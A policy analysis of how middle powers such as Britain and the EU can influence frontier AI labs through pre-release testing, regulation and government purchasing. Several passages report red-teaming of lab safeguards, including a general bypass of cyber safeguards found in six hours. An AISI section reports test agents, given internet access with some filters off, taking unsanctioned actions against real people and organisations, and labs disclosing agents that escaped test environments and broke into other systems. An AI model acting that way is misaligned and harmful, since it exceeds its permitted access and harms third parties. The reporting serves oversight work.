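AISI can't legally demand a model. At the AI summit Britain hosted in November 2023, leading labs agreed to let it test their models before release. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 a Commons committee was worried by suggestions that the labs weren't doing so. Access later improved. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that after Anthropic launched Mythos in April 2026, a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released models, including on Mythos.

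The testing is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and help labs secure their systems, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. To assess the risks, testers use a version of the model with some safeguards switched off, so they can see what it could do for an attacker if its safeguards failed. To help labs with security, they attack the safeguards themselves.

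In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI models with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal rules on biological misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI attacked the prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked them again. The teams met about once a week from May until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

The labs get skilled help in return. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and working out how attackers think, which a company can't easily hire. OpenAI also expects such partnerships to increase AI adoption, presumably because customers trust a product more if a government has tested it.

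### Three changes to safeguards

In the 2025 work on biological misuse, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI fixed software, changed how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of the classifiers that look for dangerous content. By the end, AISI thought the whole system was substantially stronger. The safeguards protected ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI sold around the world.

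The same year, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. It did so because of a discovery by British and American testers, who had examined several versions of the classifiers that guard its Claude models. Anthropic didn't separate the two governments' findings in its account, so it's unclear how much credit AISI deserves.

The third case is less satisfactory. In 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a general way around its safeguards against cyberattacks in only six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

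Britain got these gains in general behaviour without buying anything. They aren't examples of leverage, though, because AISI gave the labs new information rather than threatening them with a loss. Some of the changes might have happened without AISI. OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which could have exposed some of the same weaknesses.

The labs also wanted to fix these problems already. When CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Asking a lab to delay a profitable model would be a much harder test of a government's influence, and AISI doesn't appear to have won such a delay.

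### When AISI's own test went wrong

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents in a cybersecurity test had acted against real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Schwab and colleagues counted nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten test runs.

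Nine of the runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs overall. Anthropic then investigated why the model had behaved this way and in October published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

AISI could lose some of its access because of the incident. OpenAI promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it judges requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Stricter conditions would be reasonable after such an accident, but they could make it harder for AISI to find out what a model can do.

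### When Washington told the labs to wait

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An official explained, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

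The administration reversed its position in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI regained access after 17 days, which seems to be the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 more than two weeks before Politico's report, so AISI may have gone without that model for over a month.

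AISI's testers lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had a memorandum with Anthropic and had chosen the company for the GOV.UK assistant. Anthropic had much more to fear from the US government than from Britain, because the US government had cut off access to the company's best models three months earlier.

### What goodwill doesn't guarantee

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee that anyone will act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model or stop its release.

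In a 3 December assurance published by UK Parliament, the Foreign Office said that AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment. This is compatible with the committee's criticism, because the minister was describing what the labs currently do, while the committee was asking what would happen if they stopped.

A law could require labs to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain. If Washington again told the labs to wait, they would have to postpone the British release or break one government's rules. Under such a law, British customers might have had to wait for Opus 5.5 in September until American officials had finished with it. The labs would lose some sales, which would give them a reason to argue Britain's case in Washington, but British companies would also lose the use of the model.

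AISI may also be able to influence the labs without early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it do more to support Britain's AI testing industry. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. If Inspect became the standard tool, AISI would help decide how labs measure safety, even for models it couldn't examine itself.

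### What the EU can do to a lab

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

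The maximum fine has risen with the labs' revenue. The law bases it on revenue from the previous financial year, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million for Anthropic and $392 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's much larger revenue in 2026 puts its maximum for 2027 above $1 billion. The hypothetical $100 million contract would earn a lab $40 million a year in gross profit. A lab in Anthropic's position should therefore worry as much about a 4% chance of the 2027 maximum fine as about a certain loss of one year's profit from that contract.

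The power to restrict sales may be stronger. If European customers supply 10% of a lab's revenue, then by the same reasoning as for contracts, the lab should accept a general change that loses it up to 10% of its revenue rather than lose the European market. The $100 million contract justified a loss of only 0.2%. But Europeans would lose the model too, so a threat to ban it is less believable than a threat to fine the company.

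By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

Some lawyers think the law's research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. No public evidence yet shows that the Commission's questions have changed a model. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins on 30 July and announced changes to its security and alignment work about a month later, so the Commission might not be the cause of even a real improvement.

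Politics could also hold the Commission back. Schwab and colleagues summarise the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that enforcement against frontier developers is fragile because the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Washington has already used tariffs and trade talks to press Britain over its digital rules.

### How few countries have binding rules

Most middle powers have provisions on general-purpose AI, but few are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these categories. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies.

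Many binding rules also target the labs poorly. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions are nearly four times as likely to cover what someone does with a system as what the system can do, so officials often can't act until someone misuses it. The duties usually fall on companies that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, which governments already regulated for other reasons.

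Governments have been more willing to set up bodies that study models, but almost all of these bodies, like AISI, lack the power to act on what they find. The study leaves out defence and national security, where some rules are secret, and its data end on 30 July 2026. At that time, Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, although neither is likely to be among the labs' largest markets.

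### How a lab can respond to a rule

A lab facing a new rule can follow it everywhere, follow it only where it applies, or delay or withdraw a product. Most of the clear recent examples involve the United States.

| Response | Recent example | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with tighter safeguards worldwide | United States |
| Comply locally | Google and Microsoft let French companies run their cloud technology to meet a French security standard | France |
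| Delay | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | United States |
| Withdraw | Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | United States |

Only the withdrawal followed a direct legal order. France's security standard affected cloud companies instead of the labs. OpenAI acted on a request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), and planned a general release within weeks.

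An older case shows that a middle power can make a lab withdraw a product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. ChatGPT returned with an age check for Italian users and a form that let people across the EU object to the use of their data in training. Italy won these changes through its privacy law, without a large contract it could threaten to cancel, but they did not affect how ChatGPT answered Americans.

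Researchers disagree about whether the AI Act will change models outside Europe. The EU's privacy law often changed companies' practices elsewhere, because once they had rebuilt their data systems, it made little sense to run a weaker version for other countries. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI is different, because a lab can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra paperwork. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that companies that sign the code will probably follow it worldwide because a separate model for each market would be expensive.

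They may both be right about different rules. If a lab has to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in Europe, the results apply wherever it sells that model. If the tests lead it to retrain the model, it is probably cheapest to sell the safer version everywhere. But if a filter or a notice is enough to satisfy a rule, the lab can easily limit the change to Europe. A government that wants to affect behaviour across markets should therefore aim its rules at the model itself, though the lab will resist those rules more.

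### Do purchases buy cooperation, or softer rules?

There is little sign that buying from a lab gets a government better cooperation on safety. AISI was working with labs before Britain signed its memoranda in 2025. GDS then moved its chatbot from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's, and AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the following year. The next lab to leave AISI out was Anthropic, which had won the chatbot work. The comparison is imperfect because the Ministry of Justice was still buying ChatGPT and the White House influenced Anthropic's decision. But if contracts had much effect on cooperation, OpenAI would have been more likely than Anthropic to leave AISI out.

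It's harder to tell whether purchases lead to softer rules. In Britain the same department, DSIT, ran the competition for the GOV.UK assistant, oversaw AISI and made AI policy. Its ministers had reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. In April 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That approach puts most of the duties on organisations that use AI rather than on the labs. In October senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

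Britain was reluctant to legislate before it made most of its purchases, and AISI's need for access to models may explain more of that reluctance than the purchases do. A minister who proposes a strict law risks annoying the companies that let AISI see their models early, and would run that risk even if the government had never bought a subscription.

Estonia and the EU are evidence that customers can be strict with their suppliers. Estonia delayed its students' access to OpenAI's app until parliament had changed the law on children's data. Both labs had agreed to give EU bodies restricted cybersecurity tools, but the Commission still questioned both companies. This may be easier for the Commission because the officials who enforce the AI Act are mostly not the ones who depend on the tools.

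If the European Commission opens formal investigations, the labs' responses could show whether regulating a lab puts a customer's access at risk. Anthropic or OpenAI might give European agencies their next restricted models later than they give them to other US allies. Washington could also cause such a delay, so the clearest evidence would be a lab withholding a model that the US government had already cleared for export.

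## Could middle powers buy in a way that gives them more leverage?

Researchers have proposed several ways for governments to get more from their AI spending. Some want middle powers to work more closely with the American labs and bargain harder over the terms. Others would spend the money on alternatives, so that governments could do without those labs.

### Importing AI as a national policy

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues for closer ties. He thinks middle powers need the best models and can't build them, so they should plan their AI imports as they would any other strategic supply. In *Import Imperatives*, he writes that the usual channels are too unreliable for this, because developers may stop releasing good open-weight models and a lab can change its prices or its range of models at any time.

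Leicht proposes that governments negotiate framework agreements with the labs. Each agreement would cover the government's own purchases and set guarantees for purchases by the country's companies. He sees OpenAI's country deals as an early version, but too limited to supply a whole economy.

Leicht's advice depends on what a government fears. If it fears rising prices, it should build software that works with several models. In a shortage, a lab might divert computing power to customers at home or to its own training, so the government should also use data centres run by different companies in different places. Leicht thinks no country can afford to protect its whole economy against a complete cutoff. He would have governments run security work on machines the state controls, and keep a weaker developer such as Mistral going as a shared European fallback.

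All this could improve access and commercial terms. A framework agreement would also bring more spending into the negotiation than a ministry's own contract, but the government doesn't control most of that spending. Anthropic knows that a bank in Frankfurt will probably keep paying for Claude whether or not the German government renews its agreement.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it untenable to think that middle powers can have much influence over how the United States and China develop frontier AI.

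### A second home for the labs

Besides money, governments can offer a lab a place to relocate. Some Europeans suggested inviting Anthropic to move after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Leicht rejects the idea in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* because Europe has too little computing power. Its public supercomputers had about 57,000 AI processors, while Anthropic had about a million Amazon chips coming into service at one project. If a lab did leave, Washington could also stop it from using computers in America.

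Leicht proposes that allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of the labs' computing power and business. These countries could offer long government contracts, investment from pension funds, lower corporate taxes and faster permits for data centres and power plants. Those that make chip equipment could give friendly labs preferential access to it. He also proposes that they let the labs train on copyrighted material at least as freely as the labs can in the United States.

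In return, the host country would gain leverage, because it could shut down the lab's data centre if the lab stopped serving it. As in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, this threat works only if the lab paid for the building, and OpenAI probably didn't pay for the one in Abu Dhabi.

Some of these offers also have drawbacks that don't appear in a budget. Anthropic has already tied an Australian investment to copyright law, so a government that grants a copyright exemption at the start gives away something the lab badly wants. Sharing the costs would be awkward too, because every member of the alliance would contribute but only the countries with the data centres would get the tax revenue and the ability to switch the centres off.

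The research group Forethought also suggests trading data centres for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It rightly adds that the more a country uses a lab's AI, the more the lab loses by cutting it off. But heavier use also makes it harder for the country to leave, and a national economy that relies on Claude would usually suffer more from losing access than Anthropic would from losing that country's business.

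### Caffarra's objection

Leicht's most disputed proposal is to trade industrial expertise for access. In his essay *Alliance Engine*, he suggested that American labs supply the models while European manufacturers supply factory data and knowledge of their industries. Governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data. Each side would need the other, so neither could take all the profit.

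Cristina Caffarra, an economist who has worked on competition cases, attacked the idea in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026). She argued that it would only move Europe's dependence on American companies from cloud computing to manufacturing.

She set out the economics more fully a month later in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). In her view, the profit from a partnership goes to whichever side can more easily do without the other. A manufacturer can choose among labs before it signs. But to be useful, the model needs access to the manufacturer's processes, trade secrets, prices and correspondence, and the manufacturer gradually reorganises its work around the model. By then the manufacturer can't easily leave, while the lab has plenty of other customers.

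Suppose, using made-up figures, that a carmaker pays a lab €10 million a year, and that switching to an equally good rival with the same annual fee would have a one-off cost of €40 million. The lab could double its price to €20 million a year, and the carmaker would still save nothing over four years by leaving.

Caffarra doesn't think a contract can prevent this, because circumstances will change in ways it doesn't anticipate. She compares the plan to Europe's experience with app stores. European companies expected fair treatment because a store needs apps, but there were only two stores for two million apps.

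Leicht doesn't appear to have published a reply, though his other essays answer part of the objection. He too doubts that contracts alone will hold, so he wants the labs to keep valuable assets in the host country. He also recommends software that can switch between models. His claim that neither side could exploit the other is weaker. It might hold for a lab that had spent years adapting its technology to one company's production line and couldn't use the work elsewhere, but a lab that sells the same model to fifty manufacturers would lose little if one left.

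GOV.UK Chat partly supports both. Britain was able to change its supplier, but that was easier because it had kept its documents, filters and instructions in its own software and because the chatbot only answers questions. A model that schedules a factory's machines would be much harder to replace.

Caffarra would rather Europe built its own infrastructure, and she points out that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap with American models. Open-weight models may not stay this competitive. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models won't remain free to download. Copies that companies already have would keep working but fall further behind newer models each year.

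### Buying from someone else

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that governments use their purchasing to support other suppliers. Participating governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in chosen fields, such as telecommunications and robotics, for a fixed period. European suppliers could compete for public contracts in Japan and South Korea, and vice versa. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them and invest before it has a large market, as Airbus did. It also gets the usage data it needs to improve its product.

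Governments could redirect money they already spend on other things. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money available for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", its largest data centres. The extra cost would come from choosing products that are more expensive or worse than the American ones. Brookings estimates that its wider programme, which includes computing, energy and chips, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years.

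International trade rules limit how far governments can favour some foreign suppliers over others. Brookings recommends using the rules' national security exceptions, and choosing suppliers by security and performance instead of nationality alone. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would add criteria other than price to public purchases of cloud services and AI, but it isn't yet in force and might not change many decisions.

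The Brookings plan would give governments little leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic in the next few years, because it mostly concerns AI for factories, hospitals and power grids. It would start with Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations. Noetra expects to have a model for robots around fiscal year 2030, and plans to train its models on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which Washington could refuse to license. If Noetra succeeds, hospitals might have a Japanese alternative to American robots, but ministries would still have no substitute for Mythos.

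Leicht is wary of forcing officials to use weaker domestic products. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log into a homegrown version of Zoom, then give up and phone. Brookings would avoid some of this by limiting the commitments to fields where legal control matters more than price, and by adapting foreign open-weight models where they are good enough.

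A true replacement for the American labs would cost far more. In June 2026, Leicht told the interviewer Tom Reed that a group of allied democracies could build a frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, and that every six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion. The project would need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips, which the US government could refuse to export. The countries could afford it together, but he doubted that any finance ministry would pay its share of a project with no clear way to earn the money back.

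### Which future is the government buying for?

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie study by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy (2026), argues that the best strategy depends on how AI develops. It sets out four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap ones.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Labs learn to stop competitors from copying their models, and Washington restricts the best models for security reasons. Winter-Levy and colleagues think a middle power's best protection may be to supply something the American AI industry can't do without. The table matches the other three scenarios to the remaining combinations based on their names. Its last column applies the two earlier bargaining conditions, that losing the contract must hurt the lab and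 that the buyer must be able to leave.

| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What purchasing could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Good commercial terms, because buyers can switch easily |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Good terms on short contracts, because today's best model soon falls behind |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Perhaps earlier access, if Washington already trusts the buyer |
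| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Very little, unless the country also controls a vital supply |

Purchasing probably wouldn't get a lab to change its general behaviour. A government's threat to leave is believable only when the alternatives are nearly as good as the lab's models, and even then the government is a small part of the lab's revenue.

A government may also face two of these situations at once, because the gap differs from task to task. Britain can use any of many models to sort consultation replies, but it has few substitutes for the best cybersecurity tools. It would do better to buy the two separately, because in a single national agreement the lab can use the service Britain can't replace to charge more for the one it can.

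### What would a group of buyers have to agree on?

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses two ways for a weak buyer to improve its position. It can align with one superpower and commit to its technology in return for guaranteed access, or it can pool resources with other middle powers and bargain collectively with AI companies.

Aligning with a superpower is quicker and cheaper, but it leaves the junior partner with few options if the superpower's priorities change. Chatham House recommends a written agreement that sets out each side's obligations and the conditions under which either may suspend it. It cites the UAE as a success, though the main concession the UAE won, the right to buy chips, came from Washington and not from a lab.

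A pool needs much more agreement among its members. They would first have to want the same thing from the lab. They could easily agree to demand local data storage, but Germany and the UAE would ask for very different rules on political speech. The members would also have to decide how to vote, who pays, and what would make them all cancel. Each would need a replacement ready on the day they cancelled. Brookings suggests a supermajority vote on major decisions, so that no single country can block them.

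Members also have good reasons to make separate deals. Suppose ten governments each pay the invented lab from earlier, which has $50 billion in revenue and a 40% margin, $100 million a year. Together they demand a general change that would drive away 1% of the lab's revenue, costing it $200 million in profit. Their contracts earn it $400 million in profit, so it should agree if it believes all ten will otherwise leave. But it could instead offer each of them $10 million off its bill. If they all accept, the lab gives up $100 million and avoids the change.

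Each government would be tempted to take the discount. In the earlier example, leaving made a government $15 million worse off in the first year, while the discount makes it $10 million better off. And if the other nine hold out and win the change, the government that took the discount gets it too, because a general change applies to everyone.

Pooling therefore works better for gains that members can keep to themselves, such as a low price or a reserved share of computing power. Brookings proposes giving shared assets only to countries that keep contributing. Members can't keep a safer or fairer general model from countries that stayed out, so they would gain least from staying in a pool that aims to change a model's general behaviour. Yet this is where middle powers would most need a pool, since no single contract is large enough to bring about such a change.

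Washington could also break up the group. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* points out that the United States has more leverage over countries one at a time than over a united bloc. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. According to Brookings, the letter would tell them that they couldn't belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, and "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. But the wording could also cover a buyers' club of American allies.

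Some people propose that middle powers pool what they sell instead of what they buy. According to guywj in *The Future's Not Set*, the investor Judith Dada proposed combining Dutch chip machines, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy to secure access to American models. These supplies would be harder for America to replace than a few government contracts. But using them as a threat can weaken the leverage they give. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korea began developing its own, as Liu (2026) notes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*.

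### How the EU bought vaccines

The best-known recent case of joint buying is the EU's purchase of Covid-19 vaccines. In June 2020, the 27 member states agreed to let the European Commission negotiate for all of them, and promised not to negotiate separately with the same manufacturers. Each country could buy doses in proportion to its population, so rich countries couldn't outbid poor ones. Germany nevertheless reserved 30 million extra doses from BioNTech.

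AstraZeneca had promised to make its "best reasonable efforts" to deliver. In the first quarter of 2021 it delivered about 30 million doses, when the EU had expected about 80 million. The Commission sued in April. In June a Brussels court ordered the company to supply 50 million doses by late September, many fewer than the Commission had asked for, or pay €10 for each missing dose. The two sides settled in September, when the worst of the shortage was over.

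In 2022 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU had eventually obtained the Covid vaccine doses it needed. But it had started buying later than Britain and the United States, and most of its contracts had no specific terms for supply disruptions. The joint purchase also led to a dispute when demand fell. The Commission had ordered up to 1.8 billion more doses from Pfizer and BioNTech in 2021, but in 2022 Poland refused to take or pay for further deliveries, and Pfizer sued it.

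The EU gained access and some commercial terms, mainly equal treatment for its members. But the supplier had made only a vague promise, so even a buyer that large couldn't force it to deliver on time, and the court's remedy came too late to help during the shortage.

Vaccines were also an easier case than AI. All the members wanted the same product, and several companies could supply it. Some of the factories were in the EU, so governments could threaten to block exports, which was a stronger threat than cancelling an order. In March 2021, Italy stopped a shipment of AstraZeneca vaccine to Australia. Europe has no similar way to hold on to a closed model that runs from the United States, although it might hold on to a data centre, as Leicht suggests.

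### Terms that one government could ask for now

A single government can improve its position without waiting for allies. The table lists five terms it could seek in its next contract.

| Term | Has a government obtained it? | Would it survive a US order? | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of service | Partly; Microsoft promises to contest a suspension in Europe, but no lab is known to guarantee supply | No, though a refund clause could | Commercial terms |
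| Notice of model changes | Only the general notice that labs give their customers | No | Commercial terms; protects local behaviour |
| Audit rights | Britain tests models by voluntary agreement; no contractual right is public | Not for a model under the order | Local behaviour; sometimes general behaviour |
| Portability | Largely, in Britain's chatbot and Estonia's school app | Yes | Commercial terms |
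| Running a model locally | Yes, with open-weight models and in a few cases closed ones | Yes for an open-weight copy; uncertain for a closed one | Access; local behaviour if the weights are open |

If a US order stops the service, a lab can realistically offer no more than a refund. For the hypothetical government that pays $100 million a year, a proportional refund for 18 days would be about $4.9 million, or two-thirds of the $7.4 million it would lose. The AstraZeneca case suggests writing the refund amount into the contract, because a promise of "reasonable efforts" leaves the buyer to argue in court about what the supplier could have done.

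Advance notice of model changes is easy for the lab to give and useful to the buyer. A government could ask for six months when both the old and new models are available, so teams like those at GDS and AI Leap can compare them and rewrite their instructions. The lab would have to keep some computing power for the old model, which a large customer could offer to pay for.

An audit right would let the government test the version it bought, or choose a university to do so. OpenAI itself has recommended such a right. The tests could reveal a political slant, or a safeguard that stopped working after an update. If they revealed a flaw in the underlying model, the lab might fix it for everyone, as OpenAI did after AISI's reports. But a buyer's contract wouldn't normally cover unreleased models, the ones AISI most wants to see.

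A government needs less from the lab to secure portability than to secure the other terms, because it can do most of the work itself. It should own its instructions, records and tests, and keep them in a form that another supplier's model can use. Chatham House also recommends setting money aside and negotiating with a replacement supplier in advance. Once a year, the government could rehearse the switch by running part of a service on the other model. This would show whether it could carry out a threat to leave, and the lab would probably hear about the rehearsal.

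The right to run a closed model locally is the hardest of these terms to get, because the parameters are a lab's most valuable property. Google is the main exception. It sells a version of Gemini that runs on a customer's own premises without an internet connection, and in August 2025 it named several Singaporean government agencies among the users. A US order might not stop such a system at once, but Google would have to stop updating and repairing it. The customer also couldn't inspect or retrain the model, as it could with an open-weight one. A government that wants lasting control over how its local model behaves will therefore often do better to accept a weaker, open-weight model.
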